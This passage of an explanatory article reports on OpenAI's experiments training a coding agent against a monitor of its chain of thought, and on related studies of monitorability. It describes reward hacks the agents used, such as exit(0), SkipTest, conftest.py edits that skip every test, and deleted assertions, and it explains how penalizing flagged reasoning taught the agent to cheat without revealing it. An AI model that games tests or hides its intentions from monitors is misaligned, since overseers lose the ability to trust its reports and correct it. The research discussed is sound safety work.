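# Training a coding agent against a monitor of its reasoning: OpenAI's 2025 experiments

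## How coding agents are trained, and how they cheat

In March 2025 OpenAI reported an experiment in which it trained an AI coding agent while a second AI model read the agent's written reasoning. Whenever the second model detected signs of cheating, the agent's reward was cut. At first the agent cheated less, and finished more of its tasks honestly, than an agent trained without the penalty. Later in training it still cheated, though less often than the other agent, and the second model missed almost all of it because the reasoning no longer showed signs of it.

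OpenAI announced the result in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) and published a longer technical paper alongside it. This account is based on the announcement and on passages of the paper that others quoted, chiefly the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. OpenAI describes the agent as a model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini, its reasoning models at the time, which write out their reasoning before they act or answer. The second model was GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model that OpenAI gave a simple prompt to detect cheating.

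### Learning from test results

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the outcome a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody has to show the model a correct solution. The method suits software well because programmers already write unit tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code on known inputs and check the output. A computer can run these tests thousands of times without anyone reading the code.

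In OpenAI's tasks, the agent receives a repository (the folder of files that makes up a software project) with part of the code missing, and is told to make all the unit tests pass. It reasons in writing, takes an action such as viewing or editing a file, reasons about the result, and repeats this until it is done. The announcement does not include the reward formula, but public work on similar agents gives a good idea of what such formulas look like.

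In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained an openly available language model on about 7,200 problems from real Python projects. Their agent could run commands, search the files, edit lines and submit its work. It received a reward only at the end of each attempt, 1 if its submission passed the test suite and 0 if not, with a deduction for attempts that ran too long.

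The procedure turned those ones and zeros into a training signal by running each problem ten times and comparing the attempts. It subtracted the average reward of the ten from each attempt's reward, then divided by their standard deviation. If three of the ten pass, and we ignore the length deduction, the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each passing attempt scores about +1.5 and each failing one about −0.65. The procedure then applied an attempt's score to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that the model wrote during it. If all ten attempts earned the same reward, the procedure discarded the group because there was nothing to compare.

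SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that researchers commonly use as a benchmark. Training the model on its own successful attempts raised the share it solved on the first try from 11% to about 20%, and the next stage of training raised it to 39%.

Suppose one of the three passing attempts passed by a trick. It gets +1.5 like the other two, and every step that led to the trick becomes more likely. OpenAI may well use a different formula, but any reward that depends only on the test results will reinforce a trick that passes the tests as much as a real solution.

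### Passing the tests without solving the task

A coding agent might be asked to write a function that counts the working days from one date to another, including both. The only test calls the function with 3 March and 14 March 2025 and checks that it returns 10. The agent could solve the task honestly by stepping through the calendar and skipping weekends, or it could cheat by writing a single line that returns 10 whatever the dates. Both solutions pass the test, so they earn the same reward.

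This is usually called reward hacking, which means earning the training reward in a way the designers did not intend. The example is only slightly exaggerated. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Nat McAleese went through the cases in OpenAI's paper and described one agent that would "just return what the tests expect without doing any work". Other cases were more elaborate, and in some the agent targeted the tests themselves.

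A test suite checks a program's behavior on a limited number of inputs, but the person who wants the program also cares about how it behaves on all the others. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, writes that passing the tests approximates the real objective, which is a correct fix. Gui's list of known hacks includes special-casing the test inputs, as the one-line function does. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this "visible-test overfitting" and counts code that branches on the names of test files, or on the exact strings a test expects, as examples.

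Testing a second pair of dates would catch the one-line function. The agent could then write two special cases, but as tests are added, writing the real function eventually becomes easier, which is presumably why test-based training produces useful coding agents at all. A large task may need many tests before that happens. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming jobs, from a parser for a simple data format up to an operating system kernel, each with two sets of tests. The agents could see the first set, which checks features one at a time, but not the second, which checks the same features in combination. In the database job, for instance, the visible tests join tables in one query and group rows in another, and a hidden test does both at once. The hidden tests require nothing beyond the written specification.

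The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. For the agent Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organized its search for a solution. One submission that was meant to be a compiler consisted of 2,900 lines of stored answers to the test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. An agent that wrote each feature in good faith but never got them to work together would also show a gap. The stored-answer compiler is a clearer case of reward hacking. This distinction also helps explain an apparent conflict over whether better models cheat less. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models, while OpenAI reports that its more capable models had become more adept at exploiting flaws in their tasks, and expects the problem to get worse as capability grows.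 These findings can both be true, because a stronger model writes less brittle code and is also better at finding loopholes.

Another remedy, used in many training setups, is to hide from the agent the tests that determine its reward. This prevents the easiest version of the trick, because the agent no longer knows that the expected answer is 10, but it still has an incentive to find out. Gui ran recent coding models in an environment sealed so that the answers could not leak, and nearly every model still looked for them, mostly on the hardest problems. Reward design remains a central challenge of the field, according to *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than 50 papers.

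### Reading the reasoning

OpenAI argues that human code review does not scale well enough to catch tricks that pass the tests, because a person cannot practically review 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer, and training produces far more attempts than any staff could read. The company proposed having another model read the agent's reasoning instead.

A reasoning model's chain of thought (CoT) is the text it writes before it acts or answers. OpenAI found that its models often stated plans to cheat explicitly in their CoT, with phrases such as "Let's hack". A CoT monitor is a second language model that reads this text and flags signs of cheating. An action monitor is given only the agent's actions, such as its code edits and commands.

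In a later essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the announcement, gave the company's explanation for why a model that is about to cheat would say so plainly in its chain of thought. Training rewards the outcome of the reasoning, so as long as nobody grades the reasoning itself, the model has no direct incentive to keep anything out of it. Training still changes the chain of thought, since in a scheme like that of Golubev and colleagues, every word of a successful attempt becomes more likely. But a cheat that begins with "Let's hack" earns the same reward as the same cheat without those words.

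Pachocki says that this was already a consideration when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. The company hid the chain of thought from users mainly to avoid pressure to make the text presentable, and secondarily to stop others from training their own models on it. He also says that the method can miss a bad tendency if the model can act on it without reasoning in words. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, likewise treats such monitoring as imperfect and possibly fragile, but still worth having. By September 2026, Pachocki was writing that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on monitoring.

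Judging a monitor takes two numbers. The *hack rate* is the share of all attempts in which the agent cheats, whether or not anyone catches it. *Recall* is the share of the actual cheating that the monitor flags. Say an agent makes 100 attempts and cheats in 40 of them, and the monitor flags 36 of those 40. The hack rate is 40 out of 100, or 40%. Recall is 36 out of 40, or 90%. (False alarms do not enter into recall. A monitor that flagged every attempt would score 100% and be useless, so a high figure only means something if the monitor also leaves most honest work alone.)

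The hack rate and the monitor's recall can change independently, which is central to the experiment. Suppose that after further training the same agent cheats in 30 attempts out of 100 and the monitor flags 3 of them. The hack rate has fallen a little, to 30%, but recall has fallen to 10%. Someone who saw only the monitor's output would see flagged attempts drop from 36 to 3 and would naturally think the problem was nearly solved. (These figures are invented.) Measuring the true hack rate requires a ground-truth check, a test for cheating that does not depend on the monitor. OpenAI had one for its experiment, but in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, its researchers concede that such a check may be impossible to construct outside an experiment.

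### What people expected beforehand

Once a monitor catches cheating reliably, developers may want to use it during training to eliminate the cheating, by lowering the reward whenever the monitor flags it. According to a well-known argument, at least some cheating would remain.

Item 27 of *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect that a superhuman AI would kill everyone, is about training a system against a detector of "unaligned thoughts." Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," because such training selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

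The argument holds even if the AI is not malicious and does not know about the detector. A penalty on flagged cheating lowers the score only of attempts that cheat and show it. Attempts that do not cheat, or that cheat without showing it, escape the penalty. Training strengthens whichever of these occurs and earns a good reward. On an easy task, an honest attempt may earn as much as a hidden cheat, but on a task the agent cannot yet solve, only the hidden cheat earns any reward.

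Yudkowsky offered this as reasoning, without an experiment, and he meant detectors in general, including tools that would look inside a neural network. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, addressed the specific case of training on chains of thought. In a March 2025 comment, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he recalled that people in internal discussions had speculated since 2023, when he was talking about it himself, and probably earlier, that training the bad thoughts out of a chain of thought would leave bad thoughts in obfuscated form. He wrote this after the result was out, so it is weaker evidence of a prediction than a text dated before the result would be. Still, the idea was clearly in circulation, and OpenAI's leadership almost certainly knew the general version. In June 2022 Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly called Yudkowsky's essay "important and well worth reading",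 though he disagreed with plenty of it.

The result surprised some people more than others. Mowshowitz wrote that he had already assumed roughly this outcome and was moved instead by OpenAI's decision to do the work and publish it. Yo Shavit, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said the results had "overhauled" his thinking about alignment.

In his earlier argument, Yudkowsky used the word "partially" for both effects and gave no proportions. If such training produced almost entirely honest work, a developer might reasonably accept the small remainder. Neither he nor Kokotajlo said in these remarks which effect would come first, or how much training a 2025 model would need to reach the second.

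## What the GPT-4o monitor could and could not catch

Penalizing an agent for what a monitor finds only makes sense if the monitor can recognize cheating. OpenAI's evidence that GPT-4o could do this comes from a training run in which it monitored an agent without the agent being penalized for what it found. The agent was one of OpenAI's most capable reasoning models at the time. GPT-4o could read the agent's chain of thought, actions and final output, whereas in the penalty experiment the monitor read only the chain of thought.

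### Two hacks that worked almost everywhere

During the run, the agent discovered two hacks that affected nearly all of its training environments. (An environment is a task with its files, tools and scoring program.) Mowshowitz identifies the hacks by their code, exit(0) and raise SkipTest.

The command exit(0) ends a program immediately and reports the number 0 to whatever started it. By convention, 0 means that nothing went wrong. If a scoring program launches the tests and checks only this number, code that calls exit(0) before any test has run looks the same as code that passed every test.

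SkipTest exploits a legitimate feature of Python's testing tools, which lets programmers skip a test that doesn't apply in the current setting, such as one that needs a different operating system. A skipped test counts as neither a pass nor a failure, so a scoring program that checks only for failures will find none.

Neither trick requires understanding the task, which is probably why they spread so widely. Writing the missing function for one repository doesn't solve the next task, but exit(0) works wherever the scoring has the same flaw, so a success on any task reinforces the same behavior. The two hacks appear as two large spikes on OpenAI's chart of the run.

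OpenAI's staff noticed each hack and patched the bugs that allowed it, and each time the hacking rate eventually fell sharply. The patches worked by changing what earned the ordinary reward. Once quitting early earns nothing, while an honest attempt at the same task can still earn the full reward, training begins to weaken the habit of quitting early that it had been strengthening.

Patching one loophole does not train the agent to avoid others, though, and OpenAI had to fix these two separately. Mowshowitz would have preferred an agent that thought it should not use exit(0) and applied the same judgment to similar tricks.

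### Hacks that fit a single task

Other hacks depended on the details of one environment. McAleese's list of cases from the paper, which Mowshowitz reproduces, includes an agent that found jar files (packages of compiled Java code) containing the solution, which someone had left there by accident. The agent decompiled them, turning the compiled code back into something close to readable source.

Another agent "stubbed out" pandas, a Python library for working with tables of data. A stub is a placeholder for a piece of software. Programmers use stubs legitimately to test one component without running the rest, but here the stub helped the agent pass the tests without doing the work.

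In the cleverest case on the list, an agent that did not have the tests wrote code that would search the project for the test file when the program ran and take the required return value from it. Hiding the tests from an agent does not stop this hack if the program can access the test file during scoring.

OpenAI writes that its monitor flagged every example in the announcement. This is weak evidence that the monitor is reliable, because OpenAI presented the examples as things the monitor had flagged. The examples do show that a general-purpose model with a simple prompt could recognize a wide variety of exploits.

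### Reading the reasoning or only the actions

OpenAI compared this CoT monitor with an action monitor to find out how much the chain of thought contributed. The CoT monitor caught nearly every hack that the action monitor caught, and others that the action monitor missed. In OpenAI's chart, the band for hacks that only the action monitor caught is barely visible. OpenAI describes the CoT monitor as far more effective.

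The CoT monitor saw the agent's reasoning as well as all its actions, so we would expect it to do at least as well as the monitor that saw only the actions. The comparison measures how much adding the reasoning helps. It does not give either monitor's recall, because the chart's description has no category for hacks that both monitors missed.

For comparison, OpenAI trained a baseline agent without the penalty. One of its attempts shows why seeing the reasoning helps the monitor so much. The agent edited conftest.py, a file where the testing tool pytest looks for instructions that apply to many tests. It added a function that runs before each test and skips it, giving the reason "Skipping all tests due to unimplemented BuildTool".

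Someone who saw only that edit might not be sure it was cheating, because programmers do skip tests for features that nobody has built yet, and the message reads like an ordinary note to colleagues. They would need to know that the agent's assignment was to make those tests pass. In its chain of thought, however, the agent had written that it could define a function "to skip all tests", and then that the code "should skip all tests", which a monitor could interpret with very little information about pytest.

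*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a 2026 work on operating coding agents, makes the general point that a record of commands, edits and test results may reveal an invalid action without showing whether the agent recognized a weakness in the scoring and exploited it. The agent's reasoning can also expose a failed exploit attempt that left nothing suspicious in the final code.

Mowshowitz wondered why the action monitor had not done better against exit(0) and SkipTest. Both hacks can leave a recognizable phrase in the code, so a simple text search might find many of them. A better prompt or a stronger model might have narrowed the gap with the monitor that read the agent's reasoning, at least for these two hacks. OpenAI's case for reading the reasoning rests partly on harder hacks. It expects the gap to widen as agents' actions become more complex, because a bug planted somewhere in a huge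 change is much harder to find than the words "Let's hack" in the agent's reasoning.

### How a weaker model can check a stronger one

GPT-4o was a weaker programmer than the agent it monitored, but its job was closer to reading comprehension than to code review. The agent's notes were often plain enough to understand without matching its programming skill, just as a person who can't write a compiler can understand a note saying that the compiler is a fake.

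This matters because developers may not have a trustworthy monitor as capable as the agent. If they suspect their strongest model might deceive them, they have some reason to suspect a second copy of it as well. A weaker model they trust more would be a natural choice if it can catch misbehavior. OpenAI's result suggests that it can when the agent writes its plans down, although *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cautions that the result is specific to the models, tasks and kinds of hacking OpenAI tested.

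In December 2025 OpenAI published a broader study of what makes a model easy or hard to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behavior. The company built 13 evaluations, comprising 24 environments, of three types:

- An *intervention* evaluation changes something in the agent's situation, such as adding a hint to the question, and asks whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the behavior changed.
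- A *process* evaluation uses a problem with only a few valid solutions, such as a piece of mathematics that requires certain theorems, and asks whether the monitor can tell which steps the agent took.
- An *outcome-property* evaluation asks the monitor to predict something that the researchers can check reliably in the output, such as whether a piece of code hacks its reward.

Unlike recall, the study's score, g-mean², accounts for false alarms. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), an outside study that uses the same metric, defines it as the product of sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and specificity, which is the share of innocent cases that the monitor does not flag.

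Suppose an agent cheats in 40 of 100 attempts, and the monitor flags 36 of those 40 and clears 54 of the 60 honest ones. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, so its score, the product of the two, is 0.81. A monitor that flagged every attempt would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity, and would score 0. One that flagged attempts at random, with even odds, would average about 0.25.

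OpenAI tested many monitors on the same model, GPT-5 Thinking. Larger and more capable monitors generally did better, and those that could reason did better when they reasoned for longer. So a monitor's strength matters, even though GPT-4o succeeded. In almost every setting, monitoring the chain of thought was also substantially more effective than monitoring only actions and final outputs. When OpenAI monitored another of its models, o4-mini, the monitor's performance improved faster with additional reasoning if it could see the chain of thought.

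Models that thought for longer tended to be easier to monitor, presumably because they gave the monitor more to read. Developers can often get similar performance from a large model that reasons briefly or a smaller one that reasons at length. OpenAI found that the smaller model can be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing and is slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax".

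The evidence for that trade-off comes from a family of models whose initial training varied a hundredfold in computing power. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well, so the exact size of the trade-off is uncertain.

OpenAI also tried asking a model about its work after it had answered, with questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The original reasoning remained in context while the model replied. In preliminary results, these follow-ups generally made monitoring easier, but they helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply without the new chain of thought behind it. OpenAI took this to mean that the models were not forthcoming in their answers to the user but revealed more in their reasoning.

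### Whether more training makes models harder to monitor

The same study covered two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and changed little after that. OpenAI cautions that these are only two runs, and that much larger ones could still reduce monitorability.

One evaluation, on sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than one could), appeared to show a decline late in a run. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, a follow-up that released part of the test suite, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the decline to a statistical problem.

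Intervention evaluations run each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it, and subtract one rate of the behavior from the other:

effect = rate with the intervention − rate without it

If the intervention gives the model a motive to fail, and the model fails 18 of 30 times with the motive and 6 of 30 without it, the effect is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. It is then fair to expect the monitor to find signs of the motive in the reasoning. If the motive makes no difference, there is nothing to find, so the researchers excluded every problem whose measured effect was zero or less.

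That rule labels too many cases as sandbagging. When the true effect is zero, about half the measurements still fall above zero by chance, and the monitor loses points for missing sandbagging that never happened. Late in the run, the average effect had fallen toward zero, so these accidental cases increasingly dominated the score.

Guan and colleagues correct for this by splitting the samples. They use 18 of the 30 in each group to decide whether a problem shows a convincing effect, and the other 12 to calculate the score, so that chance results in one part cannot inflate the other. After this correction, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified from about step 600 onward, too few to report a score. The decline therefore no longer counts as evidence that monitorability worsened, but the late steps do not show that it held up either.

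By September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra had reported that the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The company's findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them. Still, The Stack's article *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026) quotes the model's documentation as reporting lower monitorability at most output lengths, so shorter outputs alone probably don't explain the drop.

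### When the agent discloses nothing

If an agent cheats without writing anything that reveals it, a CoT monitor can detect the cheating only from the agent's actions, and not at all if it cannot see them.

According to Guan and colleagues, a chain of thought can fail a monitor by omitting relevant information or by expressing it in a form the monitor cannot understand. An omission doesn't matter if the monitor can fill it in from general knowledge, as when an agent doing long multiplication leaves out that 2 × 2 = 4. But general knowledge isn't enough to fill in an agent's unstated intention to disable the tests.

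A stronger monitor can help when reasoning is hard to understand, but not when the reasoning leaves out the relevant information. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) offers some evidence of this from models that had learned to hack faulty rewards. Replacing a weak monitor, gpt-4.1-mini, with the more capable gpt-5.6-luna raised two versions of the g-mean² score by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. On the coding task, the reasoning sometimes contained a draft of the solution, which the stronger monitor could check against the question. Elsewhere the reasoning had collapsed into short, uninformative phrases. On a task where a language model judged the answers, the stronger monitor gave no improvement.

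*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measured how often open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run, acknowledged the influence of misleading hints. A monitor that read only the final answers would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged this influence, which is a strong argument for reading the reasoning. In 11.8% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it, and the study suggests examining the model's internal activity to catch those. Following a hint is much simpler than hacking a test suite, so these percentages may not apply to coding agents.

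Reading a model's reasoning can make a monitor worse at catching violations. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found cases where a small monitor caught a violation from the answer alone but cleared the same answer after reading the model's justification. These cases became more common as training went on.

In a response to OpenAI's paper that Mowshowitz quotes, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic worried that people were treating "just don't optimize against the CoT" as a cure-all. In OpenAI's penalty experiment, the agent learned during training to stop revealing its cheating, and the monitor's recall collapsed. Hubinger argued that the same failure could occur without such training, because a sufficiently smart deceptive model could choose to keep its deception out of the chain of thought.

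### What happens when developers patch only what they see

The monitor's blind spots also complicate the patching that worked well against exit(0) and SkipTest. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's researchers say it is unclear whether patching only the bugs they find through CoT monitoring is "pushing the model towards reward hacks our monitor cannot find" instead of toward the behavior they want.

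A set of training environments might have ten loopholes, eight of which the agent writes about openly and two of which it exploits without comment. If staff read the flagged attempts and close those eight, the monitor will miss all the remaining cheating, even though the agent has become no more secretive. The other two loopholes still earn reward, so further training may lead the agent to use them more.

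Patching the scoring puts much less pressure on the agent to hide its cheating than penalizing its reasoning does. Once staff have fixed the scoring, exit(0) fails whether or not the agent's reasoning mentions it, so the agent gains nothing by hiding that trick. Under a penalty, the agent earns more for the same cheat if its reasoning doesn't mention it. The researchers describe the pressure from patching as possibly "very slight", and they had found no empirical evidence of it.

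The absence of known hacks that the monitor missed is only mildly reassuring, because finding them would require a ground-truth check or some other method besides the monitor. Mowshowitz takes a stricter view than the researchers, arguing that any use of the monitor's findings that affects a model applies some pressure, and that the pressure accumulates. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns of a similar problem outside training, where automatically rerunning an agent until the monitor raises no warning selects for runs that get past the monitor.

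Leaving known bugs in place would hardly be better, because a hack that works in nearly every environment rewards the agent for avoiding the work that training is supposed to teach. Developers can rely less on the monitor by auditing the scoring programs directly, or by having people inspect a random sample of the attempts it did not flag. Both methods are slow and involve the same difficulty of reviewing code that led OpenAI to use a monitor, but they can reveal loopholes that the agent never mentions.

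## How the monitor's verdict entered the reward

When OpenAI's staff noticed exit(0) and SkipTest in the large training run, they repaired the scoring by hand. In the penalty experiment, OpenAI automatically lowered the agent's reward whenever its chain of thought triggered the monitor. The company calls this "CoT pressure." The agent still earned reward for passing the tests, so its total reward depended on both its code and its written reasoning.

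Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, a Google DeepMind post, use the same arrangement as their running example and write the reward as a sum:

total reward = output reward + CoT reward

The output reward depends only on the final result, which here is whether the code passes. The CoT reward is based only on the text of the reasoning and here is either zero or a deduction.

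OpenAI's announcement does not give the size of the deduction. *HACKTRACE* (2026), a later study of cheating in code generation, trained a small open model with a formula of the same general kind:

reward = R − λψ

R is 1 if the code passes the visible tests and 0 if it doesn't, ψ is the monitor's score between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much that score counts. OpenAI writes of the agent "triggering" the monitor, which suggests that the verdict is yes or no and ψ is either 0 or 1.

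A monitor's verdict can enter training in other ways. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares a deduction that grows with the monitor's score, a fixed deduction above some threshold, and "screening", which drops flagged attempts from training. Developers can also use the monitor only after training, by having the agent make several attempts and discarding the flagged ones. OpenAI tried this too, and Mowshowitz reports that it did not help much.

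### Comparing the two agents

OpenAI trained the baseline agent on the test results alone and the other agent under CoT pressure. The baseline is needed because an agent's behavior changes a great deal during training even without a penalty. It gets better at the tasks, and it may also discover new ways to cheat. If the penalized agent had solved more tasks midway through training than at the start, that alone would not show that the penalty had any effect.

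The announcement follows both agents over epochs of training (an epoch is one pass through the set of training tasks) and plots three shares of their attempts:

- good solutions without cheating
- cheating that the monitor caught
- cheating that the monitor missed

OpenAI must have run the monitor on the baseline agent too, since the charts divide that agent's cheating into caught and missed. But the monitor's verdicts did not affect the baseline agent's reward.

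The three shares don't have to add up to 100%, because an agent can also try honestly and fail. The hack rate is the sum of the two kinds of cheating, and the monitor's recall is the caught cheating divided by that sum. From the first two charts alone, a reader could not tell whether an agent had stopped cheating and was failing honestly or had started to hide its cheating.

### Counting what the monitor missed

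The third share can only come from a ground-truth check, and the need for one limited the kind of task OpenAI could use.

Mowshowitz describes the task as a toy, a "honeypot" open to a simple hack that would be very easy to detect. A honeypot is a temptation set up on purpose. Researchers who know in advance what the cheat looks like can write a program that checks every attempt for it without reading the agent's reasoning.

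Wong and colleagues built a coding environment that shows how such a check can work. They gave a small open model programming puzzles and told it that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its answer. If the model's answer defines its own run_tests(), that version replaces the real one, and the model can write it so that anything passes. The researchers also ran the genuine tests. An answer that passes the model's own tests but fails the genuine ones is a hack, regardless of the monitor's verdict.

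They sort answers more finely than OpenAI does, with one class for answers that replace the tests but also solve the puzzle, and another for answers that try to cheat and fail at it. OpenAI's first chart counts only good solutions with no cheating, so it presumably excludes an agent that solved the task but also tampered with the tests.

Getting a clean measurement required an artificial task. In *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), his post on the results, Kokotajlo was pleased that OpenAI had done the experiments "in a real-world setting", but that description fits the large training run better than a task with one easy hack. An agent may also need very little written planning for a simple hack, in which case leaving the plan out of the chain of thought would hinder it less than it would for a hack that takes many steps to work out.

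### What the monitor did not see

In the penalty experiment, OpenAI showed the monitor only the chain of thought, to isolate the effect of supervising it. If the monitor had also read the code, a drop in flags could have meant that the agent had changed its reasoning or that it had learned to make its edits look innocent, and the researchers would have had to separate the two effects.

The restriction made cheating much easier to get away with. In one attempt that OpenAI published, the penalized agent deleted the line of a test that compared the program's output with the expected value and replaced it with an instruction that does nothing. Anyone reading the edit could see that it disabled the check. OpenAI says this kind of hacking was possible only because the monitor could not see the agent's actions.

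Josh Levy, commenting under Kokotajlo's post, argued that the result depended largely on the monitor not seeing the agent's actions. An agent penalized for writing about hacking can either stop hacking or hack without mentioning it, and Levy thought the second was easier. He expected that the agent would "almost certainly" have stopped hacking if the monitor had also seen its actions. He quoted OpenAI's researchers conceding that it "may be more natural to give the monitor complete information". But he was less sure that showing the monitor actions would work in general, because an action can be a bare decision at the end of a long chain of reasoning and give the monitor little to judge.

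OpenAI's experiment therefore does not show what happens when a monitor with the full record sets the penalty. This matters in practice because developers already train this way. *The Verification Horizon* describes a 2026 training setup for coding agents in which a monitor audits the whole attempt for suspicious ways of getting information. The penalty applies to individual tokens and reduces the reward for the shortcut itself.

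Some evidence suggests that letting the monitor see both the reasoning and the code is not enough by itself. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay that leans toward allowing some training of this kind, summarizes an experiment in which Anthropic trained its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 to slip flaws into code without a monitor noticing. When the monitor read both, the model learned to use its reasoning to persuade the monitor that the flaw was harmless. When Anthropic added a second monitor that read only the code, the model could no longer use its reasoning to succeed more often without setting off the first monitor. This partly supports Levy's hunch, but Anthropic was rewarding the model for planting flaws, whereas OpenAI's agent could have earned its reward honestly.

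In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) trained models against monitors that saw the output but not the reasoning, and found that the reasoning could still become misleading.

The monitor in OpenAI's experiment was also static, meaning that nobody updated it as the agent changed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, thought the most important finding was that training against a static monitor will likely produce an agent that hides its reward hacking. Mowshowitz, who quotes the remark, puts less emphasis on "static" because he expects much the same result from a monitor that changes during training. The experiment didn't include such a monitor, so it can't settle the disagreement.

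### What each kind of attempt earns

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the penalty changes the agent's incentives. Passing the tests adds 1 to the reward and a flag subtracts 1, which is the *HACKTRACE* formula with λ set to 1. An honest attempt passes 30% of the time, and a hack always passes. The monitor flags 90% of the hacks that the agent writes about openly in its reasoning and 5% of those it leaves out, and for now it never flags honest work.

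| Kind of attempt | Chance of passing | Chance of a flag | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 30% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Open hack | 100% | 90% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Hidden hack | 100% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Without the monitor's penalty, the open hack and the hidden hack each earn more than three times as much reward as honest work, and the agent gains nothing by hiding. The penalty lowers the open hack's reward below that of honest work, as the developers intended. It barely reduces the hidden hack's reward, so the hidden hack becomes the best option by a wide margin.

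Raising the penalty helps only if the monitor flags the hidden hack more often than honest work. In this example, if the monitor never flagged honest work, the hidden hack would earn less than honest work on average once the penalty exceeded 14 times the reward for passing the tests. But an agent that hides its cheating well produces reasoning that looks honest, so the monitor should flag both about equally often. If it flags 5% of each, the penalty lowers both average rewards equally, and the hidden hack stays 0.70 ahead however large the penalty is.

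Whether honest work earns more reward than hacking also depends on how hard the task is. With the original penalty of 1, honest work earns more on average than the open hack if it succeeds more than 10% of the time, but it has to succeed more than 95% of the time to earn more than the hidden hack. Wong and colleagues found a related effect in runs without a monitor. Every run ended in reward hacking on problems that their model could initially solve 20% of the time, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set that it could initially solve 49% of the time.

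They also give real figures for the choice between cheating and honest work. Their model earned 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, a hack earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. The model solved about 35% of the problems honestly at the stage when hacking tended to start. If the monitor wrongly flagged a tenth of honest attempts, an honest attempt would earn 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 on average. Honest work therefore earns more, but by the same arithmetic hacking would earn more if the monitor's accuracy fell below about 83%.

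The researchers simulated this monitor by flipping 10% of the true labels at random, so its mistakes followed no pattern that the model could learn to exploit. They also trained against real monitors, including a language model that read the answers. These were about as accurate at the start, or more accurate, but most of the runs still ended in reward hacking. The model wrote no chain of thought, so the study does not repeat OpenAI's experiment, but it suggests that a monitor's average accuracy matters less than whether its mistakes are predictable enough to exploit.

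Training can't reinforce a behavior until the agent tries it, however high that behavior's average reward would be. If the agent has only made honest attempts and open hacks, honesty is the best behavior available to reinforce, and the agent should cheat less. Mowshowitz makes this point about OpenAI's result, saying that fooling the monitor is the "optimal" solution but is harder to find than not cheating.

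However, the first hidden hack could have a large effect. Suppose training compares ten attempts at the same problem, as in the scheme Golubev and colleagues used, and that on a hard problem all the honest attempts fail and the monitor flags every hack but one. That hack earns 1 and the other nine attempts earn 0. After subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, the hack scores +3, about twice what each success scores when three of the ten succeed. So the outcome depends on which behavior appears first in training, and on whether training then runs long enough for the other to appear.

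## What happened as training went on

OpenAI's three charts follow both agents through training. On each chart, OpenAI marks where the baseline agent and the "pressured" agent (trained under CoT pressure) start to cheat. It describes the curves in words without giving figures, so readers can learn from its account which agent did better on each measure but not by how much.

### An early improvement

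At first the penalty helped. OpenAI's researchers write, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that it brought "a strict improvement" at "relatively low levels of RL optimization". The pressured agent was more capable than the baseline agent and cheated no more often, though OpenAI's announcement calls the capability gain small.

OpenAI does not explain there why a penalty on an agent's reasoning would help it finish more programming tasks. The most likely reason is that rewarding hacks weakens the reinforcement of honest solutions. Schemes like that of Golubev and colleagues reinforce attempts that score better than others at the same task, so a successful hack reduces an honest solution's advantage. If the penalty cancels the hack's reward, training reinforces the honest solution more strongly.

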